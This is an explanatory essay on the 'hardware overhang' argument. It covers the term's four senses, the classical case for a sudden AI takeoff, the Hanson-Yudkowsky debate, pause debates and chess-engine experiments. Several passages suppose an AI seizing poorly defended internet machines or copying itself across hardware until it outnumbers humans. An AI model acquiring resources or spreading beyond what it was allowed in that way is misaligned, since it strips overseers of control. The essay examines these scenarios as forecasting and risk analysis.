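# The hardware overhang argument, from the classical theory of sudden AI takeoff to the debates over pausing

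## What "hardware overhang" means

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computing power that artificial intelligence could suddenly put to use. Suppose programmers finish the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Suppose it runs on one ordinary computer, and a million suitable computers already stand in offices and data centres, busy with other work. The owners of those computers can copy the program onto them, and within days the world goes from having no such programs to having a million. If the programmers had finished thirty years earlier, when one suitable machine would have cost a fortune, they would have had a single copy, and the number could have grown only as fast as factories made more machines.

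The hardware overhang argument is that powerful AI will arrive more abruptly, and therefore more dangerously, if plentiful hardware exists before the software does. Writers on AI risk began making this argument around 2010, as a forecast about a distant event. From 2023, opponents of a pause in AI training also used it, arguing that chips would keep improving during the pause and that developers would leap ahead once it ended. The phrase has a different meaning in each argument, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

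### Compute, training and inference

Researchers call the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system its *compute*. They count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip does per second, so a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s does roughly 10^20 FLOP in a day. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), a customer can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips from a cloud provider for weeks to months, for up to tens of millions of dollars. That is enough for a training run on the order of 10^24 FLOP, about the size of the run behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model.

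Modern AI systems use compute in two stages, *training* and *inference*. In training, a developer passes a very large amount of text or other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. A training run takes weeks or months on many chips and produces a file of parameters. Inference is running the finished model to do work, which takes far fewer chips per copy. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and needs about 8 to run.

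The same reader explained why the mismatch grows. Training a model three times larger takes nine times as much computation, but running it takes only three times as much. Training computation depends on the number of parameters times the amount of data, and developers tend to increase both together, while the computation needed to produce one word of output depends only on the number of parameters. So when a large training run ends, its developer already has enough chips to run a great many copies of the model.

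Capability also depends on *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. An example on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Computers solved a benchmark production planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Production planning is a narrow kind of problem, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for AI, but the example shows that software can contribute more than hardware.

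The two factors in that example multiply, and the same multiplication gives *effective compute*:

effective compute = compute × gain from algorithmic progress

A developer with four times the chips and a method three times as efficient can do what would have taken twelve times the chips under the old method. The two factors aren't independent, though, because researchers need chips to try out new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also slows progress in methods.

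The last term is *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one years or decades. The meaning of this word has shifted too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took up the idea of hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014), used it for what happens after somebody builds AGI, whereas the AI researcher Paul Christiano includes the acceleration that comes before.

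### A term without an agreed definition

In March 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common, according to his *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept useless because a developer with good enough methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim that the hardware is enough means something only relative to the methods of the time. He added that the world's total hardware matters less to a forecaster than how much developers are using and how much one of them could use if it wanted to.

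The replies to Stein-Perlman used the term in several ways, which supported his point. One commenter defended something close to the answer he had rejected, arguing that it is worth asking whether the field is one or two easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than today's largest runs use. Another listed seven things he used the word to mean, including the chance that a small group far from the frontier makes a breakthrough, the amount of easy progress that researchers have missed, and the gap between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it. A third proposed splitting the term into "pre-AGI" and "post-AGI" overhang, then corrected his definition of the second when a reader could not follow it.

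Most of these uses fall under four senses. "Compute overhang" and "computing overhang" are used in all four, so readers can't tell which sense is meant from the choice of noun.

**Run-copies overhang** is the oldest sense of the term and the one in the opening example. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners turn that hardware over to AI, there will probably be a great many powerful systems soon after the first. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a lot to run and stays rare for a while.

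The definition doesn't specify whose hardware it is. In 2018 it was natural to picture general-purpose machines being diverted from other work. Once training runs had grown to thousands of chips, the developer's own cluster could supply the overhang. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post of April 2024, adopts the AI Impacts wording and applies it to the developer's cluster, with no idle computers elsewhere. A reply on the AI Impacts blog to the comment about GPT-4 calls this the "inference is cheap" meaning and says it has become less common. The reply grants that the mismatch deserves notice, because a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model file having a lot of it. But it doubts that small changes in the mismatch should affect anybody's decisions, since the absolute price of running a copy seems to matter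 more.

**Scale-up overhang.** Stein-Perlman thought it better to avoid the term, but for those who wanted a definition, he said there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Six months later, in *Cruxes for overhang*, he added that one could measure it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and some company could do a useful run of 10^28 FLOP within months, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

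The obstacle in this case may simply be reluctance to spend. Andy Jones made this argument in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could have paid for a training run a hundred times larger. But GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter, and Jones conceded that several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply.

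The size of the overhang therefore depends on what "quickly" means. Epoch AI's estimates of the delay range from close to zero, for a developer that rents chips, to four to five years, when investment reaches about $300 billion and someone has to build a new chip factory. There is also a limit to how much developers are willing to spend. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a "ramp-up" phase, in which developers can still raise their spending, from a "ramped up" phase, in which the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to. In the later phase, training runs grow only as hardware gets cheaper and the economy grows, so a sudden jump of several orders of magnitude is no longer possible.

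**Algorithmic overhang.** LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* also applies the term to cases where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did, even if every chip was already busy. The first AGI might use its compute badly, and a better design, which the AGI itself might help to find, would soon get much more out of the same chips. The entry's reason for expecting this is that natural selection produced the human brain without aiming for computational efficiency, so the brain's methods are very unlikely to be the most efficient route to intelligence. The entry adds that AGIs needing only a small fraction of the available hardware could multiply across countless computers, so an algorithmic overhang can turn into a run-copies overhang.

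The commenter who proposed the term "post-AGI overhang" was trying to describe the same thing. His corrected version holds the amount of compute fixed and compares the intelligence of the first AGI to the intelligence a more efficient design would achieve.

**Pause overhang.** In the last sense, the overhang builds up while a rule limits AI progress. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagines a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities that governments then lift completely. Chip-makers keep improving their products during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train with far more compute than anyone could have used before it began. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack essay, adds that algorithms also improve during a cap on training, unless the rule restricts research too. The same money then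 buys a larger run, and each FLOP in that run does more. The essay proposes a cap that rises slowly, so that capability keeps growing and part of the gap closes along the way.

A pause overhang differs from a scale-up overhang in its cause. Once somebody lifts or evades the rule, the gap is a scale-up overhang like any other. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that if the rule lasts and nobody evades it, the gap has no effect, since it doesn't matter what developers would do without the rule. The Substack essay argues that even then, as chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, and the reward for breaking the rule rises.

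The size of the jump after a cap depends on how quickly developers can catch up. Suppose the largest training run would grow fourfold a year without a cap, and a cap holds it constant for three years. If developers can catch up fully, the first run after the cap is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times larger than the last one before it. If they can only resume growth at the old pace, the largest run is about four times larger a year after the cap ends, and the cap has delayed growth by three years without causing a jump. Stein-Perlman, who set out these two models, expected the truth to lie somewhere between them but did not claim to know where.

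| Sense | What is idle or wasted | What releases it | Does a pause enlarge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-copies | Chips that could run copies, in other uses or in the training cluster | Completion of the software | Yes, if chip production continues |
| Scale-up | Chips and money that developers could put into a larger run | A decision to spend, or a rival's success | Yes, if developers would otherwise have scaled up |
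| Algorithmic | Capability that better methods would get from the same chips | Discovery of those methods, perhaps by AI | Unclear |
| Pause | The difference between the largest permitted run and the largest feasible one | Repeal, expiry or evasion of the rule | Yes, by definition |

The effect of a pause on post-AGI overhang is unclear because a pause could make the overhang larger or smaller. If AGI arrives later, its developers will probably have more hardware, and they may succeed with a cruder method that leaves more room for improvement. The commenter on post-AGI overhang reasoned along these lines when he said that an earlier AGI means a smaller overhang. But research on methods could continue during a pause on large training runs, and each improvement found then would leave one fewer to discover after AGI. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress in methods depends on investment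 in compute, a pause that cuts this investment would weaken that second effect.

### Which sense each argument needs

The classical argument relies on run-copies overhang. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, uses "hardware overhang" in this sense, and Bostrom's discussion belongs to the same line of thought. Calculations of how many copies a training cluster could run also concern this kind of overhang. By contrast, *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) tested how well modern chess programs play on old computers, so it measured algorithmic overhang despite its title. A large result in that test shows that old hardware had unused potential, but not how much spare hardware there will be when AGI arrives.

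Overhang arguments against pausing assume that a pause overhang would become a scale-up overhang once the pause ended, so they are only as strong as the case that developers could catch up quickly. It is less clear which sense of overhang Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, meant when he cited compute overhang in 2023 as a reason to prefer building AGI sooner. The commenter on post-AGI overhang could only guess that he meant the algorithmic one.

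The same event can also move two of these quantities in opposite directions. When a developer spends ten times as much on its next training run, the scale-up overhang shrinks because less room remains for anyone to scale up suddenly. But the run-copies overhang grows, because training compute rises faster than the compute needed to run each copy, so the larger cluster can run more copies of the new model. Heavy spending on AI chips is therefore evidence against the scale-up version of the argument and for the run-copies version.

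## The classical argument that late software would find idle hardware

Writers on AI first used the growth of computing power as a reason to expect human-level AI soon. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute this "hardware argument" to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In their summary, computers more powerful than a human brain will become inexpensive within several decades, and programmers will probably write software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The classical overhang argument grew out of doubts about whether the software would follow that quickly.

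### Hardware as powerful as a brain

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) supported the hardware argument with an estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions that carry signals between neurons. If each synapse carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as 5 bits, the brain does roughly 10^17 operations a second, and Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher. Moravec had estimated 10^14 operations a second. Engineers already knew how to make a computer detect edges in an image, which is part of what the retina does, so he scaled up the computing power needed for that to the whole brain.

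The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had machines that fast to themselves.

For the software, he expected researchers to imitate the brain's learning rules, which he thought might be few. The cortex looks much the same across regions and even across species. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the basic principles within about fifteen years, by 2012, but called this a wild guess.

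Hardware progressed on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, exceeding Moravec's estimate of the human brain's processing power, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Critics of the hardware argument, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the philosopher David Chalmers, had objected that having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg largely agreed. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he observed that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped in some fields, such as chess, but better software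 often seemed to bring larger jumps.

He attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, steps that have to happen one after another. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers can't design the next experiment until they have the results of the last. He thought ten thousand people working for one year probably could not do what a thousand people do in ten years. If so, progress will be slow and intermittent however many chips there are.

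### Early and soft, or late and sharp

Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Sandberg, of Oxford, presented their argument at a conference in Munich in October 2010. They considered what follows for the speed of takeoff both if the critics are right and if they are wrong, so the argument holds in either case.

The argument starts from the premise that an AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it runs on. With more hardware, the same AI could run faster, be made larger, or run in more copies. How abrupt the takeoff is then depends on how much spare hardware there is when the first human-level AI appears.

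If hardware is the limit, programmers could build the AI as soon as they had a big enough computer. Somebody will then build it about as early as anyone can afford to, and it will use nearly all the computing power its makers can pay for. Sandberg pictured a project running on the future counterpart of Sequoia, a large American supercomputer, or of Google's servers. Little hardware would be left for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than the supply of hardware grew.

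If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past the point of human equivalence while researchers are still looking for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, hardware is far better than a single human-level AI needs. The developers can immediately run many copies, or very fast or very large versions, so the intelligence explosion can be sharp.

People who think the software will be easy should therefore expect an early takeoff that begins gradually, while those who think it will be hard should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. The argument counts against the view that AI is less worrying because the software is so difficult, since that difficulty would make its eventual arrival abrupt.

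A late takeoff could still be smooth, though, if human-level AI needs far more hardware than the brain estimates suggest. Bostrom's 2005 postscript mentions Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue neuron by neuron. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, some 77,000 times what Blue Gene/L could do. With a doubling every 18 months, supercomputers would need about 24 years to get there. If no method that needed less computation turned up, human-level AI would arrive around 2030 and still have no spare hardware. The argument depends on the lag between affordable hardware and working software, and the calendar date is only a rough guide to that lag.

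### What a twenty-year lag would do

Suppose that in some year a computer able to run one human-level AI costs $100 million, a little more than the US government paid for leading supercomputers in the late 1990s, but nobody yet knows how to write the AI. Suppose also that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that researchers finish the software 20 years later. Price-performance would have doubled about 13.3 times by then, so a dollar would buy about 10,000 times as much computing.

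The computer that cost $100 million now costs $10,000, so a project with the original budget can run 10,000 copies of the AI on the day it works. Had the software been ready at the start, the same annual budget would have paid for one copy, and falling prices would have raised that to 10,000 over the next twenty years. With the overhang, the increase from one copy to 10,000 takes only as long as copying the program.

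The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. Bostrom's paper mentions doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months at different points in the history of chips, and these give very different multiples:

| Lag between hardware and software | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 20 years | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 years | 1 billion | 1 million | 33,000 |

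The date when the overhang would begin is also uncertain. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and the higher estimate differ by a factor of 1,000, which is ten doublings, or 15 years at one doubling every 18 months. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the software would arrive could not have said whether the overhang would be a factor of 10 or 10,000.

Multiplying computing power also does not multiply ability by the same factor. According to a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while the computing behind them grew exponentially. Running many copies partly avoids this problem, because 10,000 copies can do 10,000 separate jobs. But research is the job that matters most for a takeoff, and the overhang argument itself assumes that a thousand human researchers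 with ten years would beat ten thousand with one, because insights come in sequence. If that is true, a sudden crowd of AI researchers should run into the same bottleneck.

Developers could instead use the surplus hardware to run a few AIs very fast, so that a long sequence of steps takes less time. An AI thinking 10,000 times faster than a person would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes. That requires hardware that can speed up each step, and a large stock of cheap chips makes it easier to run more copies than to run each one faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly also objected that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, since progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

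### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made both points, about extra hardware and about speed, in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has planned would take fifty years. It then gets far more computers by renting them or taking over poorly defended machines on the internet. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold. But every later improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, and so be worth more. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can turn a reaction that dies away into one that sustains itself.

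He pointed out that a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, but he suspected that a well-designed program running on a mid-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain. If he was right, there was already a hardware overhang in 2008, whatever the brain's true computing power.

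Hanson's reply rested partly on the career of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had understood the key ideas years before almost anybody else and had a skilled team, but the team never became radically productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI software is like this, it improves in small steps and people put more computers to work on it at each step, so it doesn't arrive on a single day with idle hardware ready to run it.

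Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about what would happen if researchers first reached human-level AI by copying a human brain into software. Hanson expected many competing firms, whose methods would leak quickly enough to keep any leader's advantage small. Shulman answered that the first team could scan a few loyal experts and make millions of copies, when the world had only thousands of such specialists. The copies would then "buy up much of the existing hardware base" in several countries and improve their own efficiency by perhaps another factor of ten. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so loyal, since twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions. Shulman also replied that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for a few months. The overhang matters to this dispute because a few months of secrecy might be enough if the hardware already exists, whereas a leader who had to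 wait for new chip factories would need years.

### Two causes of a sudden transition

Anna Salamon, a colleague of Shulman's, discussed the speed argument in terms of Shulman and Sandberg's two cases. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, by the time somebody designed the software there might be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed. She returned to the subject with Luke Muehlhauser in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*.

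Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, then gave equal weight to two possible causes of a sudden handover from human to machine control. One was "computing overhang" and the other was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. In their version of the overhang argument, AIs copy themselves across the available hardware until they outnumber humans, and they may think thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

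For the copies to outnumber people, the lag would have to be longer than the example's twenty years. At $10,000 a copy, seven billion copies would cost $70 trillion, close to the world's entire economic output in 2014. After thirty years, a copy would cost about $95 and seven billion about $670 billion, which large economies could afford. So the claim is reasonable for a lag of about three decades with a steady 18-month doubling, but doubtful if the lag is much shorter.

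Bostrom gave the argument its best-known setting in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*. According to her summary, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people, or the AI itself, put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely but did not rule out a slow one.

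Hardware is one reason for low recalcitrance in Bostrom's model. A project that has a working AI can scale it up by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Over a longer period, Moore's law improves the machines, and a surge in demand for AI could raise prices and so increase production. He similarly argued that a human-level AI that can read quickly could become much more capable by absorbing the content of the whole internet. Effort also rises, at first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI does more of the work itself. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else.

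In this model, a hardware overhang multiplies the system's abilities once, and recalcitrance returns to its earlier level when all the spare machines are in use. As in Yudkowsky's example of the uranium pile, a lasting explosion requires the gain to carry the AI past the crossover, the point where it drives most of its own progress. Grace doubted that the crossover would be close. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, she reasoned, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their working time, and the company would make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. A firm can therefore use its own products every day and still be far from the crossover.

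Thorstad later made a broader criticism along these lines in *Philosophical Studies*, arguing that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the singularity hypothesis rest on assumptions about growth that neither adequately supports.

### Would developers leave cheap hardware idle?

Grace also objected more directly to the overhang itself. If the first human-level AI used very little hardware, its makers could buy a great deal more. But she thought it would be surprising if they had not already done so, since cheap hardware is useful and can partly make up for weaker software. Similarly, she argued that developers would surely have had the system read most of the internet before it reached human level. A project that struggles up to that level will probably have used every source of improvement it could find, so the remaining gains would be smaller than they seem when one imagines an AI appearing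 fully formed at human level.

Grace objects that researchers can often partly make up for worse software with more computing, so they buy hardware until the next machine costs more than it is worth. The first human-level AI would then run on a large, expensive computer even though software had held it back, and the hardware surplus would shrink towards what Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case predicts. Frontier developers have since bought hardware in much this way.

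A reader in the discussion suggested two ways to rescue the overhang argument. First, there may be a discrete jump in the ability to use the resource. Less intelligent systems may be unable to read at all, or the right algorithm may be so different from existing ones that it does not work until somebody has all of it, and adding hardware to the older methods beforehand gains nothing. The same reader pointed out that the defender then has to explain the jump in software without appealing to the overhang. Second, a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more computers. This would matter a good deal to nine men in a basement but much less to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could already afford them.

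The argument therefore requires hardware to be nearly useless for general intelligence until researchers find a missing insight, and very useful afterwards. Bostrom allowed for this, saying that recalcitrance could be very low if researchers found one last key idea when much else was ready. A commenter on Grace's summary agreed that this is conceivable but said that it rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology. Yudkowsky drew evidence for a missing insight from evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have brains of broadly similar anatomy, but only humans developed science and industry, which might mean that general intelligence appears when a last component falls into place. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lineages have been separate long enough for considerable complex adaptation.

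Paul Christiano answered the evolutionary point in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that became the standard case for gradual takeoff. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for their ability to do science or build technology, so that ability could change greatly once selection began to favour it. AI developers aim for useful abilities and measure their progress, so he thought they should find the easy gains much earlier. He expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

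His general reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already be worth a great deal. On this view, investors start buying computers for AI well before it reaches human level, so little hardware useful for AI is still idle by the time it does.

A defender of the missing insight can reply that a slightly worse AI without the insight could not use the spare hardware, so it would not show anyone how valuable that hardware was about to become, while one with the insight would itself be the sudden arrival. This reply works only if the insight comes in one piece. If it comes in twenty pieces that each make hardware somewhat more useful, developers will buy more hardware after each of them. The dispute therefore depends on how lumpy progress in AI software is, the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008.

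*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) also describes how researchers need chips for experiments to develop new methods, which is a further reason to doubt long lags. A twenty-year lag would mean that researchers still could not find the right idea even as the computing they could buy per dollar to test ideas grew 10,000-fold. This could happen if the obstacle was conceptual, as Sandberg suspected, but a larger overhang implies more failed searching.

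### Would an early takeoff be soft?

The objections so far concern the late, sharp case. The soft case also has a gap, because a hardware-limited AI could still improve quickly by finding better ways to use its hardware or by speeding up production of more.

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) discusses an older argument about production. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and AIs take over the work when they reach human equivalence. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. This is compatible with Sandberg's claim, which was only that an early explosion would grow like Moore's law at the start, but that gradual start may not last long.

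*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, while developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. The paper therefore focuses on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and reports preliminary evidence that one is possible. If it is, a sharp takeoff would not require a hardware overhang.

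Whether software alone could do it depends largely on how well AI researchers can manage without extra chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the growth of algorithmic quality as the result of two inputs, research compute and research labour, where better algorithms supply more AI labour on the same chips. Four quantities decide the outcome. The first, φ, measures how far past progress makes further progress easier. The strength of the response to extra research effort is λ, and γ is the weight of compute in that effort. Finally, σ measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. Algorithmic quality grows explosively on fixed hardware if:

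- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1 and labour substitutes easily for compute
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1 and each input needs the other

If φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the sums are 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5, so an explosion occurs only in the first case. When σ is below 1, extra AI researchers end up waiting for compute, so research effort hits a ceiling. An explosion would then require φ > 1, which is hard to believe because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

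The same bottleneck weakens the case for a late, sharp takeoff. An overhang provides chips for running copies of an AI, but copies doing research also need chips for their experiments, and both uses draw on the same stock. A project with enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers might do better to run 1,000 and use the remaining chips for experiments.

On a mailing list, Sandberg once named seven factors that might determine how quickly intelligence could amplify itself, including economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, and the demand for hardware relative to supply. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel took up these factors in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and said that the list made the case against an explosion easy to refute. An overhang removes the hardware limit and eases the investment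 limit, but it helps much less when an AI has to run laboratory experiments or wait for clinical trials.

### Slowing hardware or hurrying software

Sandberg thought a sharp, unpredictable takeoff would be dangerous because it would catch most societies unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and a strong first-mover advantage would tempt them to compromise on safety. From this he drew two pieces of policy advice, both for a world where software is what limits AI progress.

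One proposed response was to prepare institutions for a breakthrough that comes late, when the overhang is large. Researchers would need to recognise the risk, and governments would need ways to limit arms races, perhaps including deliberately slowing Moore's law. If software is the limit, slower chips would shrink the overhang without much delaying the first AI. If hardware is the limit, they would delay the AI and leave the takeoff about as gentle as before. On the argument's own terms, slower chips do little harm to safety in either case. Sandberg saw that the difficulty was political. Most people would not expect the breakthrough, so they would have little incentive to maintain costly protections against it, and he asked, "who would want to slow down Moore's law?"

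His other proposal was to shorten the lag by removing the software limits now, while hardware is still scarce. He admitted that this was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it already. As an alternative, he suggested speeding up brain emulation through more work on scanning and neuroscience. An emulation copies its software from a person, so he expected hardware to be the limiting factor. He also thought emulations would be easier to make safe than designed AI. But if neuroscience turned out to be the limiting factor, emulations would also arrive after a hardware overhang had built up.

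This second proposal is an early form of the later argument for speed, which holds that developing AI sooner is safer because there is less spare hardware for it to expand into. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives another reason for speed. Cheap and abundant hardware would let more organisations afford to build a superintelligence, possibly including small or poorly funded teams. The paper suggests that large, well-funded teams might therefore spend heavily to stay at the frontier of hardware, so that one of them builds it first. It also concedes that this could accelerate AI development and leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, so the net effect on risk could easily be harmful. Sandberg's second proposal has the same drawback, since each year by which faster software research shortens the lag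 is one less year to learn how to make the AI safe.

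## Experiments that separate the gains from hardware and from software

A late takeoff is sharp only if researchers find a software advance that is large, sudden, and possible without first getting much more hardware. Experiments on chess programs and language models bear on all three conditions.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon compared two programs that played at the level of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions a second, and Deep Junior did so in 2003 with 0.015 trillion. On these figures, chess software became 100 times more efficient in six years. The comparison is rough because much of Deep Blue's power came from 480 custom chess chips, whose work doesn't convert neatly into ordinary instructions.

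hippke got a cleaner comparison by running one program at many speeds. He took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, varying how many positions it could examine in a game. He then estimated which old processors could have examined that many in the time a tournament allows. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% of the points. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 managed 70 million. With the right software, then, a home computer could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. hippke put the overhang at its largest at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

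In his first version, hippke had kept the memory constant, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines. In 2021 Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a more careful and reproducible version, and hippke redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time he used Stockfish's recorded speed on old processors instead of a general measure of processor speed. The date at which Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer moved from 1994 to 1997. The home programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the gap was about ten years, where by his reckoning the first version had implied about fifteen. The new dates are still uncertain, because the match between computing speed and year could be off by a factor of a few. He also ran Stockfish unchanged, and a programmer who adapted it to old machines might have got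 a few times more performance out of them.

The new data also show that the overhang has a limit. Starting from about 17 million positions a move, hippke halved the compute twelve times. The first seven halvings lowered Stockfish's rating by 325 points in total, and the last five lowered it by 1,074. No software performs well on a very slow machine, and hippke guessed that future chess programs would never gain more than three orders of magnitude on old hardware. If AGI is similar, better software would make many existing computers useful, but not the weakest ones.

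In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano pointed out that new chess programs are better partly because their developers wrote them for faster computers. He therefore proposed two matches between a new program and an old one. In the first, both run on the old hardware, which measures how much better the new software is at the task its predecessors faced. In the second, the old program gets as much modern hardware as it needs to catch up, so the result also includes the new program's adaptation to bigger machines.

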